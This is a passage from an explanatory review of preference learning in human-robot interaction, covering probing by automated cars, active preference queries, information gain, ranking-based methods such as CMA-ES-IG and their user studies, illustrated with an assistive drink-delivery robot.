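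The probe is most dangerous with distracted drivers, the ones it is designed to detect, because they may not slow down as an attentive driver would when the car inches into the intersection. The car did withdraw from distracted drivers in the study, but it has to start each probe before it knows whether the driver is distracted. Avoiding a crash was also only one term in a weighted sum, so the car could in principle accept some risk of a crash to make a sufficiently informative movement.

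Probing a driver can also change how she drives. Sadigh and colleagues mention that a defensive driver might turn aggressive when the car tests her, and they note that they did not study whether people would accept being probed. In a later simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people drove significantly differently around automated cars that yielded, did not yield, or responded to them. A driver's reaction therefore depends partly on how the car behaves.

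Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, tested an adapted version of the Sadigh controller on twenty drivers in virtual reality. The drivers came in pairs and were told they would meet only each other, but in half the trials the other car was automated. Drivers spent significantly longer looking at the automated car and felt safe less often after merging with it. Thirteen noticed that cars of some colours behaved differently, and one described "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour". All thirteen changed how they drove. Five took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead, and eight became more careful, one only slightly. Scarì and colleagues describe changes to the controller's vehicle dynamics and reward weights but do not say whether it was seeking information, so the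 discomfort may have had other causes. Even so, if a car tests the same people repeatedly, they will soon adapt to it.

Some later systems deliberately influence the person. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) rewards a car both for learning a driver's intention and for influencing her to cooperate. At a simulated intersection, the car edges forward, the other driver takes this as a commitment to go first, and she yields. The car then infers that she is cooperative. That is good enough for crossing a road, but it would be a poor way to learn a preference, because a person can give way to a robot without wanting what it does.

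### Moving closer to see whether she leans back

The robot with the drink can run a similar test by rolling closer to the woman's wheelchair than it needs to and watching whether she flinches or leans back. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to want it a metre away or to be comfortable with it at half a metre. It learns nothing by stopping at a metre, since she would sit still in either case. At half a metre, it expects her to lean back 80% of the time if she wants more distance and 10% of the time if she doesn't. If she leans back, its belief that she wants a metre rises from 0.5 to 0.89, and if she sits still, it falls to 0.18. On average, moving to half a metre removes 0.40 bits of the robot's initial one bit of uncertainty.

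To use the car's objective, a designer would first have to add the user's discomfort to it. Suppose approaching her lowers her reward by 2 points on average. With λ at 0.1, the probe scores 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, so the robot approaches. With λ at 0.3, it scores 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so the robot stays where it is. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much of her discomfort a bit of information is worth.

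Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that hand-tuned terms of this kind are hard to design and give inconsistent results. Their planner has no separate reward for information. It builds a tree of possible futures that branches on how the person might respond, and in each branch it plans with what it would have learned by then. As in the assistance game, it acts to learn only if that improves its expected performance. They tested it in simulated driving.

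Safety needs different treatment from comfort, because no amount of learning should justify a collision with someone who cannot move away. Hu and Fisac make safety a hard constraint, so the plan may not enter a set of forbidden states. For the drink robot, these would include touching her or her chair, exceeding a speed limit near her, and holding a hot drink over her lap. Chakravarty and colleagues add a limit on how bad the worst outcomes can be. Their car simulates 100 futures for each way the driver might behave, averages the penalty for the worst five, and rejects a plan if that average is too high.

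In 500 simulated runs per situation, the car completed 96% of merges and 94% of crossings. An earlier planner that probed for information without regard to risk completed 82% and 78%, fewer than one that limited risk but did not probe (87% and 84%). The simulated drivers reacted predictably to probing, which makes the method look better than it would with less predictable drivers. Even so, it failed in some dense, fast traffic, sometimes with a crash. Limiting how bad the worst simulated outcomes can be protects the woman only if the simulation includes what can happen to her, such as a spasm that throws her arm against the glass.

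If weak muscles keep her from leaning back, the robot will misread her stillness, just as it misread her silence when she could not reach the stop button, and it may then stop too close to her every day. To avoid this, the robot needs reaction probabilities that fit her. If she leans back 10% of the time whether or not she minds the robot being close, it learns nothing by approaching her and has no reason to do so. Even a visible flinch is ambiguous, since it may show surprise more than dislike. Sadigh and colleagues knew which drivers were distracted because they had handed them the phone, but nobody can check a guess about her preferred distance that way.

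The car's nudge is easier to justify because the car could not ask the other driver. An assistive robot can say, "I'll come closer, tell me when to stop." Warning a distracted driver would change the attention the car was trying to measure, but this request doesn't change how close the user wants the robot to come. An unannounced approach makes most sense for a user who can't answer questions, but that user may also be the least able to object.

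### Few assistive robots probe

Little published work examines physical probing by assistive robots, and recent systems that learn preferences mostly do so by asking. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) proposes a robot arm that learns what its user wants through queries, then moves to carry it out. Shankar and colleagues showed videos to people with paralysis to learn their preferred speed and distance. Physical probing also calls for caution because users want a say in how a robot helps them. Dennler and colleagues cite findings that people can feel a fully autonomous physical assistant reduces their agency, and they seem unlikely to feel more in control with a robot that secretly tests them.

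An older study of social interaction comes closest to having a robot watch for a flinch. *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues, describes a robot that read small body signals and used them to adjust its distance, gaze, speed and timing. It used policy gradient reinforcement learning, which tries variations in behaviour and shifts towards those that score better. A pilot study with twelve people showed that the robot could adapt to individual preferences this way. However, the robot learned by trial and error and did not plan movements for what they would reveal.

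In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020), the software chooses its actions to learn what the user wants, but the user makes the movement that reveals it. She steers a robot arm with a joystick or with switches in a headrest. These control only one or two directions at a time, so she has to keep changing between sets of directions, called control modes. If two cups stand side by side, a command to go left or right shows which one she wants, but a command to go up does not. At the press of a button, the software picks the mode in which her next command should reveal the most about her goal. The better it can guess her goal, the more it helps.

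Eight people tried this after the researchers explained what the button did. With the headrest, they needed significantly fewer button presses than when they changed modes themselves, but with the joystick, the extra requests offset the saving. They were no faster with the feature, and they completed 148 of 160 trials with it, compared with 94 of 96 without it. Most preferred having it, though only half called it user-friendly. Participants often pressed the button and then left the chosen mode without giving a command in it. Gopinath and Argall suggest this may be because participants didn't see how their commands would help the robot infer what they wanted. The researchers planned a larger study with motor-impaired users.

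## Choosing which two robot movements a user should compare

A robot can learn a user's preferences openly by showing her two movements and asking which she prefers, but each comparison takes her time and attention. In active preference learning, the robot chooses the pairs it expects to learn the most from. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to continuous movements, such as the path of a car or the sweep of a robot arm. People often find such movements hard to demonstrate and to score with a number, but they can usually say which of two they prefer.

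### One round of comparison

The robot assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the drink example, and tries to learn her weights, w. A round has five steps:

1. The robot draws a sample from its belief, perhaps a hundred sets of weights, each standing for one kind of user she might be.
2. It generates pairs of movements that start from the same situation.
3. For each pair, it uses the noisily rational formula to predict how likely each kind of user is to pick each movement.
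4. It scores the pairs from these predictions and shows her the pair with the highest score.
5. She picks a movement, and the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

The algorithm then starts again with the new belief. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes the procedure for simulated driving. Both clips show the same road and another car behaving identically, and only the user's car moves differently. The features are distance from the edge of the road, position in the lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. The algorithm creates both movements from scratch by adjusting steering and acceleration to raise the score.

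Planning the best series of questions generally takes too much computation, so the robot plans only one question ahead. The designer's main remaining choice is which score to use in step 4.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues scored a pair by how much of the belief her answer should eliminate. The robot begins with a total probability of 1, spread over all the possible weights. When she gives answer q to pair Q, it multiplies the probability of each w by P(q | Q, w), the chance that a user with those weights would have given that answer. The total is now less than 1, and the missing part is the volume that the answer removed. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the objective as

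volume removal = E_q E_w [1 − P(q | Q, w)]

This is the probability of the answer she does not give, averaged over all her possible answers and all the weights she might have. For two movements, it equals 2 × P(first) × P(second), where P(first) is the robot's overall probability that she will pick the first one. Sadigh instead uses the smaller of P(first) and P(second), and shows that both formulas select the same pair. Both are highest when the robot assigns the two answers equal probability.

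This is like a guessing game, where the best question splits the remaining possibilities in half. Leaving aside errors from sampling and imperfect optimization, a robot that looks one question ahead is guaranteed to need at most about three times as many questions to remove 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy. In simulated driving, the method found the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or that picked them from a ready-made set.

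### Two pairs with the same score

Suppose that the robot considers it equally likely that the woman with the drink likes a fast approach or a slow one. Pair A shows two approaches whose speeds differ by 22 centimetres per second, and in pair B they differ by only 2. If each 10 centimetres per second is worth one point of reward to her, up or down, the noisily rational formula with β = 1 gives these numbers:

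| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she picks the faster one if she likes it fast | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Chance that she picks the faster one if she likes it slow | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Left of "fast" and "slow" if she picks the faster one | 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.275 and 0.225 |
| Volume removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief in "fast" after rescaling | 0.90 | 0.55 |

For both pairs, either answer removes half the volume. With pair A, nearly all the removed volume comes from one hypothesis, so a single answer makes the robot 90% sure of her preference. With pair B, the removed volume comes almost equally from both hypotheses, and rescaling returns each to nearly its previous volume. To become 90% sure, the robot would need eleven more answers for one speed than for the other, which would take about 88 comparisons on average.

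Volume removal gives the pairs the same score because it depends only on how unsure the robot is of her answer. The robot can be unsure because it does not know what she likes, or because the movements are so alike that even she would choose almost at random. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical movements, the extreme case, get the highest possible score. In their example, a robot knows only that a user wants it to reach for a plate at between 0 and 10 metres per second, and it asks her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

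They explain that the method still worked in practice because the search for the best pair is so hard that the algorithm usually gets stuck on another pair with a good score, which may be more informative than the true optimum. A better optimizer could therefore have made the questions worse. If users can also answer "about equal", identical pairs no longer score highest, but with the settings Bıyık and colleagues used, an identical pair still scores 0.64 out of a possible 0.67.

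### Information gain

Their alternative is to choose the pair that should most reduce the robot's uncertainty about w. With H for entropy, measured in bits, there are two equivalent ways to write this:

information gain = H(w) − E_q [H(w | q)] = H(q) − E_w [H(q | w)]

The first version takes the robot's uncertainty about the user's weights before she answers and subtracts the uncertainty it expects to have afterwards. The second, which is easier to compute, takes the robot's uncertainty about her answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew her weights. This remaining uncertainty is high when she would find the choice hard.

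For both pairs in the example, the robot's uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit. If the robot knew her preferences, it would still have an average uncertainty of 0.47 bits for pair A and 0.993 bits for pair B, so the information gain is 0.53 bits for A and 0.007 bits for B. Two identical movements, which the old score ranked as the best possible question, now rank as the worst because their information gain is zero. The new score takes about as much computation as the old one.

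Bıyık and colleagues call such questions easy, and they got this result without adding a separate term for ease. In their model, though, "easy" only means that one movement has a clearly higher reward than the other. The pair can still be hard for a person to judge, for instance if the movements differ in speed, distance and height all at once.

The 2019 paper also claimed a guarantee for information gain like the one for volume removal. The longer journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), withdraws this claim because the necessary mathematical property does not hold when the robot adapts its questions to earlier answers. It adds that the volume removal guarantee was never very meaningful, since the volume removed from a belief before rescaling is a poor measure of what the robot has learned. The case for information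 gain therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### Simulated users and real ones

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a Fetch arm. For each task, they generated 500,000 random pairs of movements and had the algorithm choose among them. A hundred simulated users with random weights answered according to the noisily rational formula. With information gain, the robot's estimate aligned with the true weights faster on all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" option.

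The simulated users also picked the lower-reward movement less often with information gain than with volume removal, especially in the early questions. But they made only slightly fewer such mistakes than with random pairs. Information gain's questions were easier in large part because it avoided the unusually hard ones that volume removal tends to produce.

Fifteen people then tried the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve worked with a real Fetch. For each task, each participant answered fifteen questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. After every question, they rated how easy it was to choose. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart in driving and tossing, but not with the Fetch.

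At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants saw the best movement according to each learned reward, and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this test on the Fetch, a real robot, because computing the best movements would have taken too long, so the Fetch results cover only the questions. The evidence that easier questions lead to better behaviour therefore comes from the two simulated tasks.

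The researchers asked everyone beforehand to rank the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. This suits a comparison of two algorithms, but someone who has just decided that speed matters more than height will answer more consistently than someone who has never thought about it.

### When to stop asking

Each answer leaves less to learn, so at some point another question is not worth the user's effort. Bıyık and colleagues give each pair a cost, c(Q), and have the robot stop when even the best remaining pair has a negative balance:

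max over Q of [information gain(Q) − c(Q)] < 0

The cost can represent the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the user has already seen, or how hard the pair is to interpret. In the main test of the rule, pairs that differed mostly in one feature had a lower cost.

Suppose that the robot can only repeat pair A and that each answer costs her the equivalent of 0.1 bits:

| Her answers so far | Belief in "fast" | Gain from asking again | Gain minus cost |
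|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Fast, fast | 0.99 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Fast, slow | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The robot stops asking questions if the user's first two answers agree and continues if they conflict. If it required each question to provide at least 0.3 bits of expected information, it would stop after one answer.

The cost is hard to set because it has to express the user's tiredness in bits. Setting it involves the same kind of choice as setting λ for the probing car. Because the rule counts bits, the robot can also keep asking about a preference that would not change the delivery.

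Bıyık and colleagues prove that their rule stops at the best moment. The proof relies on the robot learning less, on average, from a given question after hearing other answers than before. This is true of a list of questions fixed in advance, but a robot that chooses each question based on the last answer may do better than the rule allows. For example, the robot learns little from asking how to place a glass in a user's hand until it knows that she wants it there and not on the table. Asking "hand or table?" might not be worthwhile on its own, but the answer could make several later questions worth asking. A robot that looks only one question ahead would therefore stop too early.

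They tested the rule only in simulation; in the studies with people, everyone answered the full set of questions. They tuned the cost on 100 simulated users and tried it on 100 others. On all four tasks, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

### Starting from a demonstration

A choice between two movements can supply at most one bit, so a robot that begins with no idea of the user's weights needs many of them. A demonstration carries more information but is less precise. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined the two in a method called DemPref. First the user steers the robot through the task once or a few times, and the robot forms a rough belief:

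b₀(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(β_D × R(demonstrations; w))

Here P(w) is the belief before the demonstrations, and R is the total reward the demonstrations would earn under the weights w. β_D measures how far to trust the demonstrations, and it is usually small because people steer robots badly. Bıyık and colleagues set it to 0.02 in most of their 2020 experiments, compared with 1 for choices between movements. The robot then refines the updated belief with comparisons.

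In simulation, one demonstration followed by ten comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. A planning program that knew the true reward produced the demonstrations, so they were probably better than most people's. On the reaching task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one because the extra demonstrations made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

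In another version, the user ranks her own demonstration and two new movements, and her favourite replaces the demonstration in the next round, so every question includes at least one reasonable option. This version helped most when the demonstration was poor. Bıyık and colleagues later proved that a robot that chooses questions by information gain should collect demonstrations before asking any, because it can then ask about what the demonstrations left unclear. In their simulations, the order made a small but consistent difference.

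Palan and colleagues had fifteen people train a real Fetch robot to reach a target while keeping its arm low and avoiding a block. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations given with a keyboard and another, DemPref, that learned from one demonstration and fifteen comparisons. They then watched the robot work in a slightly different layout. Significantly more of them thought DemPref did the task better and would choose it again (p = 0.02 for both). Many of the robots trained on demonstrations alone never tried to reach the target because they had learned to put avoiding the block ahead of almost everything else.

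But participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use. Many struggled with the keyboard, and several complained that the computer took too long to produce each pair (about 45 seconds, or eleven minutes for fifteen pairs). One said it was "tricky to understand/infer" what they were being asked in the comparisons. These pairs were chosen by volume removal, and complaints like this one led the researchers to test whether choosing them by information gain would help.

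The woman with the drink may gain less from DemPref than these participants did. If able-bodied volunteers found it hard to steer a robot arm with a keyboard, she may find it exhausting or impossible. A carer could give the demonstration for her, but the robot would then start with an estimate of the carer's preferences. Even a good demonstration can differ from what the person wants the robot to do. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people want an automated car to drive less aggressively than they do themselves.

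### What the method takes for granted

The robot can only learn about features that somebody has given it. If the woman dislikes the whine of the motor at certain speeds and no feature measures noise, no number of comparisons will reveal this, and the robot will attribute her choices to speed or distance. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit curves of many shapes. This model can represent a preference for a medium distance without a special feature for it, but a designer still has to include distance as a feature.

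The basic method also assumes that the user's weights stay the same from one question to the next. If she wants a brisk robot when she is thirsty and a slow one when she is tired, the method will average the two. Bıyık describes later types of queries that handle preferences that change during an interaction, as well as rankings and sliders that let a user show how strongly she prefers one option.

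The robot's formula for her choices must also match how she actually chooses. Suppose her hand slips and she selects the wrong clip one time in five. The information gain of pair A then falls from 0.53 bits to 0.17, so the robot may do better to skip a question that would be useful with another user. If the robot does not know about the slips, it will be 90% sure after her first answer when it should be 74% sure. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the user. They showed in simulation that a robot can learn one part of that model, the smallest difference a person notices, while it learns her preferences. It learns more slowly this way than if it had known that difference from the start.

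Finally, she must be able to watch both movements, remember the first while the second plays, and choose. Comparing fifteen pairs means watching thirty clips, which is difficult for someone with poor sight or memory and tiring for many others. None of these papers mentions older or disabled participants. The DemPref study reports that six of its fifteen participants had worked with robots before. The tasks were not assistive either, and nobody judged a movement that would bring a robot close to their own body.

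Even questions that are easy to answer may mislead the user about the robot's progress. A robot that seeks information asks about what it does not yet know, so its clips do not show what it has learned. Bıyık and colleagues cite later research by Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, who found that such questions can make people think the robot has not understood them. A user who believes this might give up early or exaggerate her answers, and the noisily rational formula would count the exaggerated answers as her real preference.

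Work from 2026 mostly changes what the user does. In Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, the user ranks several movements at a time. Shankar and colleagues use a large language model to reduce the burden on people with paralysis.

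## Teaching a robot arm by ranking its movements

A robot that picks questions for their information gain doesn't try to show the user movements she likes. It can nearly learn her preferences while still showing her movements that look no better to her than the first ones, so she may conclude that her answers have no effect. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm designed to avoid this, called CMA-ES-IG (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy with Information Gain). The user ranks a few movements at a time, and the robot looks for the next set near the ones she ranked highly.

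### Why the most informative movements are mediocre

Suppose that the drink robot's deliveries differ only in speed and distance, each scaled so that 0 is medium. The possible deliveries fill a circle of radius 1, so an extreme speed rules out an extreme distance. The robot has already worked out that the woman wants a slow approach. It is unsure only whether she would like the robot to stop a little farther away or a little closer, and considers these two reward functions equally likely:

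R = −0.94 × speed + 0.34 × distance

R = −0.94 × speed − 0.34 × distance

Under either one, the best delivery scores 1 and the worst −1. With β = 1, two of the pairs the robot could show her compare as follows:

| Pair | Information gain | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Medium speed, as close as possible or as far as possible | 0.08 bits | 0 |
| Slow, a little closer or a little farther than medium | 0.01 bits | 0.88 |

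Information gain is highest when the robot cannot predict her answer but she would find the choice clear. The robot cannot predict her answer if both deliveries score the same under its best estimate of her preferences, so they must differ in a direction at right angles to that estimate. She finds the choice clearest when the deliveries are as far apart as possible. In a circle, the pair that meets both conditions lies at opposite ends of a diameter, and its average score is zero.

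So after saying several times that she wants a slow robot, she watches two deliveries at medium speed. Deliveries chosen at random would score just as well on average. The slow pair is much closer to what she wants, but the robot would learn only an eighth as much from it.

### One ranking, two updates

CMA-ES, the older method inside CMA-ES-IG, is a general technique for finding good solutions by trial. Other researchers have used it to adjust an exoskeleton until walking takes the least energy. It keeps a normal distribution over the features of possible movements. The mean is its current best guess, and the covariance matrix sets how far, and in which directions, it searches around that guess. CMA-ES-IG uses the distribution in rounds:

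1. The robot draws many combinations of features from the distribution.
2. It sorts them into clusters, one for each movement it will show, and takes the most central member of each cluster, called the medoid.
3. It finds the stored movement closest to each medoid and shows these movements to the user.
4. She ranks them.
5. The robot updates its belief about her weights by Bayes' rule.
6. It shifts and reshapes the normal distribution towards the movements she ranked highly.

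For the update in step 5, the robot treats a ranking as a series of choices. If she ranks A above B and B above C, she has picked A from all three and then B from the remaining two:

P(A, B, C) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B) + exp R(C)] × exp R(B) / [exp R(B) + exp R(C)]

A person can rank three movements in six ways, so a ranking can provide up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two. It provides much less when the movements are all good. Suppose the woman sees three slow deliveries, one at medium distance, one a little closer and one a little farther, and ranks the farthest first and the closest last. The robot's estimate of the probability that she wants more distance rises from 0.50 to 0.59. A single answer about the medium-speed pair would have raised it to 0.66.

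The clusters are a shortcut, because finding the set of movements with the highest information gain takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the set. Their medoids are quick to find and usually differ clearly from each other. But the medoids depend only on where the samples lie, not on the robot's belief about her weights, so in this version of the algorithm, "information gain" amounts to showing her clearly different movements.

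Plain CMA-ES leaves out the clustering, so as its distribution narrows, it tends to produce movements so alike that people rank them wrongly. These errors can lead the search away from what people want. Choosing movements by information gain alone keeps them distinct, but the search never concentrates on the good ones.

### How much accuracy the user's experience costs

Dennler and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 simulated users, each of whom ranked four movements thirty times. Alignment measures how well the robot's estimate matches the user's true weights. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Quality is the average score of the movements on offer. A longer version of the study, from 2026, gives these averages over the thirty rounds:

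| Number of features | Alignment: information gain | Alignment: CMA-ES | Alignment: CMA-ES-IG | Quality: information gain | Quality: CMA-ES | Quality: CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The zeros for information gain reflect the same problem as in the drink example. When the robot used information gain to choose its movements, they were no better than random ones, however much it had learned.

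With four or eight features, though, information gain learned the user's weights significantly more accurately than CMA-ES-IG. With four features, the movement the robot would have chosen for the user fell short of her best one by an average of 0.27 points over the thirty rounds with CMA-ES-IG, and by 0.12 with information gain. CMA-ES-IG learned more accurately only with sixteen features or more, where it was also far faster. With 32 features, it took about 5 milliseconds to prepare a set of movements, while information gain took over 6 seconds. For a robot that has to learn only speed, distance and where to put the glass, CMA-ES-IG gives up some accuracy to show the user better movements.

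The 2026 version adds simulations of landing a spacecraft, driving a car, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice, all with four features. CMA-ES-IG again offered much better options, and the researchers conclude that its accuracy was within 0.03 of the other methods on every task. But their figures for the voice are inconsistent. The main results give CMA-ES-IG an alignment of 0.80 and information gain 0.85, while the appendix gives 0.93 and 0.94.

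### Handovers and gestures

Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then taught two real robots. The JACO2, a robot arm, handed them a marker, a cup and a spoon. Blossom, a small tabletop robot, made gestures to express happiness, sadness and anger. The JACO2 had a library of 1,000 handovers, each lasting nine seconds, and Blossom had 1,500 gestures. A neural network called an autoencoder compressed each handover into four numbers and each gesture into six, which served as the features.

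Participants spent five minutes with each algorithm on each robot, without knowing which algorithm they were using. They watched three movements at a time and ranked them by dragging boxes on a screen. They could keep one movement in a box marked "Favorite", which the researchers added because people in a pilot study wanted to look back at earlier movements. A button showed the robot's current estimate of the best movement.

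After each five minutes, they rated how easy the robot was to teach and how much it had changed because of them, both from 0 to 8. After using all three algorithms on a robot, they ranked them from 0 (worst) to 2 (best). The averages for both robots together were:

| | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Robot adapted to the user | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
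| Overall rank | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

Participants found CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than CMA-ES (p = 0.016), with averages about half a standard deviation apart (Hedges' g = 0.56). CMA-ES-IG and information gain did not differ significantly in ease of use. Participants also felt that the robot adapted more with CMA-ES-IG than with information gain (g = 0.41, p = 0.009) or CMA-ES (g = 0.38, p = 0.033).

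The overall ranks differed much more, with effect sizes of 1.75 against information gain and 1.26 against CMA-ES. People seem to have cared a lot about seeing the robot improve, even though their ratings of that improvement differed only modestly between methods.

These results cover only the experience of teaching. The researchers had no independent measure of what each person wanted, and they did not ask whether the final handover or gesture suited the participant. In the simulations with four features, the number used for the handovers, information gain learned more accurately. Some participants may have preferred an algorithm that learned their preferences less well. The researchers also pooled the data from the two robots because the sample was small, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the handovers, the task closer to physical assistance.

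### Questions that show what the robot knows

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) keeps information gain as an aim and adds a second. In its example, a robot arm that puts away dishes has already learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative question compares a movement that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and does not stack them. Someone watching would think the robot was still learning where to stack them.

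They model the person as a kind of detective. If a feature varies between the movements in a question, she infers that the robot is unsure about it. If the feature stays the same, she infers that the robot has learned it. Suppose the robot would now stack the dishes perfectly (0 on a scale of stacking error) and carry them at a height of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 because it is unsure. A question Q has its own averages and standard deviations, and the model says

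P(Q | what the robot has learned) ∝ exp(−squared distance between the two sets of numbers)

If both movements stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, the numbers match exactly and the exponential is 1. If the higher one also has a stacking error of 1, the average error and its standard deviation both become 0.5. The squared distance is then 0.5, and the exponential falls to 0.61. The robot prefers questions with a high score of

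information gain + λ × probability she gives to what the robot has really learned

The designer again chooses the weight λ. A robot that optimized only the second term might show two movements that both stack the dishes and wander up and down at the same average height. She would see that the robot was unsure about height, but it would learn nothing from her answer. As the robot learns, the information gain of further questions shrinks towards zero, so the second term increasingly determines which questions it asks.

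In an online survey, fifty people watched questions that the robot had chosen only for this second term, and they could tell which preferences it was still unsure about. In simulations, the robot learned as quickly with the combined method as with information gain alone. Simulated users learned no more about the robot's progress from purely informative questions than from random ones. These users interpreted questions exactly as assumed in the model, so the tests with people are stronger evidence.

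Ten people with an average age of 23 taught a Fetch arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects by answering eight questions per task. They found the combined method's questions easier and more revealing (p < 0.01 for both). They noticed no significant difference in what the robot finally learned, but a study of ten people could have missed a small one.

In a second study, ten other participants, with an average age of 25, could stop teaching and let the robot work on its own as soon as they thought it was ready. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. Participants stopped after about six questions with the combined method, but answered all twelve with information gain alone.

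Habibian and colleagues also secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup a participant wanted it to pick up. With the combined method, participants recognized that the robot had learned the other two preferences but not this one. With information gain alone, they were unsure about all three. For an assistive robot, this could matter more than asking fewer questions, because a user who knows what the robot has failed to learn can watch for that mistake or tell a carer about it.

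Some participants did not know which feature to judge by when one movement had the right height and the other the right stacking. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot first works out which features a user's earlier demonstrations taught well, which they taught badly and which are irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, treats the badly taught ones as unknown and assumes the irrelevant ones have almost no weight. Then it shows the user two movements that differ in a badly taught feature, names that feature and asks the user to focus on it.

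In simulation, starting from this corrected belief improved on standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the corrected belief and the spoken explanation each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The method assumes that people follow the instruction completely. If the robot asks the woman to judge only distance and she picks the slower delivery because speed frightens her, it will count her answer as a preference about distance.

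### Features from other people's browsing

The autoencoder in the handover study learned how movements differ physically, but those differences may not be the ones people care about. Two gestures can have nearly the same joint angles, yet one can look fearful and the other excited. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) looked for better features in what people do when they browse a robot's options. Here the user explores, by trying out whatever looks interesting.

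Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find things in a room. They needed a signal for each of four situations, such as searching for an item or having found it. Each signal combined a video, a sound and a head movement, from a library of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. Participants could choose a favourite from three options at a time, or scroll through up to a hundred and try any of them on the robot. On average, they made 15 choices among three options, spending 27 seconds on each, and tried 73 options while browsing, spending 9 seconds on each.

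The researchers' method, CLEA, assumes that the options someone tried have something in common that the ignored ones lack. It takes two options from one of these groups (A and P) and one from the other (N), and trains a neural network to reduce

max[d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0]

where d is the squared distance between two options in the feature space. The loss reaches zero when N is farther from A than P is, by at least the margin α. Over many such triples, the network learns features that place options with similar appeal close together. Nobody has to label anything, because the data come from people customizing the robot for themselves.

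To test the features, 42 new people ranked five options at a time, ten times each. Dennler and colleagues tested three versions of CLEA: alone, combined with an autoencoder, and combined with a variational autoencoder, a related kind of network. They compared these with features from four networks that did not use CLEA: an untrained, random one, a large pretrained one and the two autoencoders on their own. They used four criteria:

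| Criterion | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How well a neural network using the features predicted people's choices | CLEA with an autoencoder was best for videos and sounds; for head movements, it tied with CLEA alone and an untrained, random network |
| Simplicity | How well a weighted sum of the features matched preferences | A version of CLEA was best in 13 of 15 comparisons |
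| Minimality | The same, with only eight features | A version of CLEA was best for videos, sounds and head movements |
| Explainability | How close people's favourites lay to examples from the first study | A version of CLEA was best for all three |

Which version worked best depended on the kind of signal, and the researchers say that only experiments can show which to use. Learning was also far from complete, as the best alignment, averaged over a hundred comparisons, was only 0.44 out of a possible 1. Still, features learned from one group's browsing helped predict another group's preferences, which could save new users some of the work.

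### Older and disabled users

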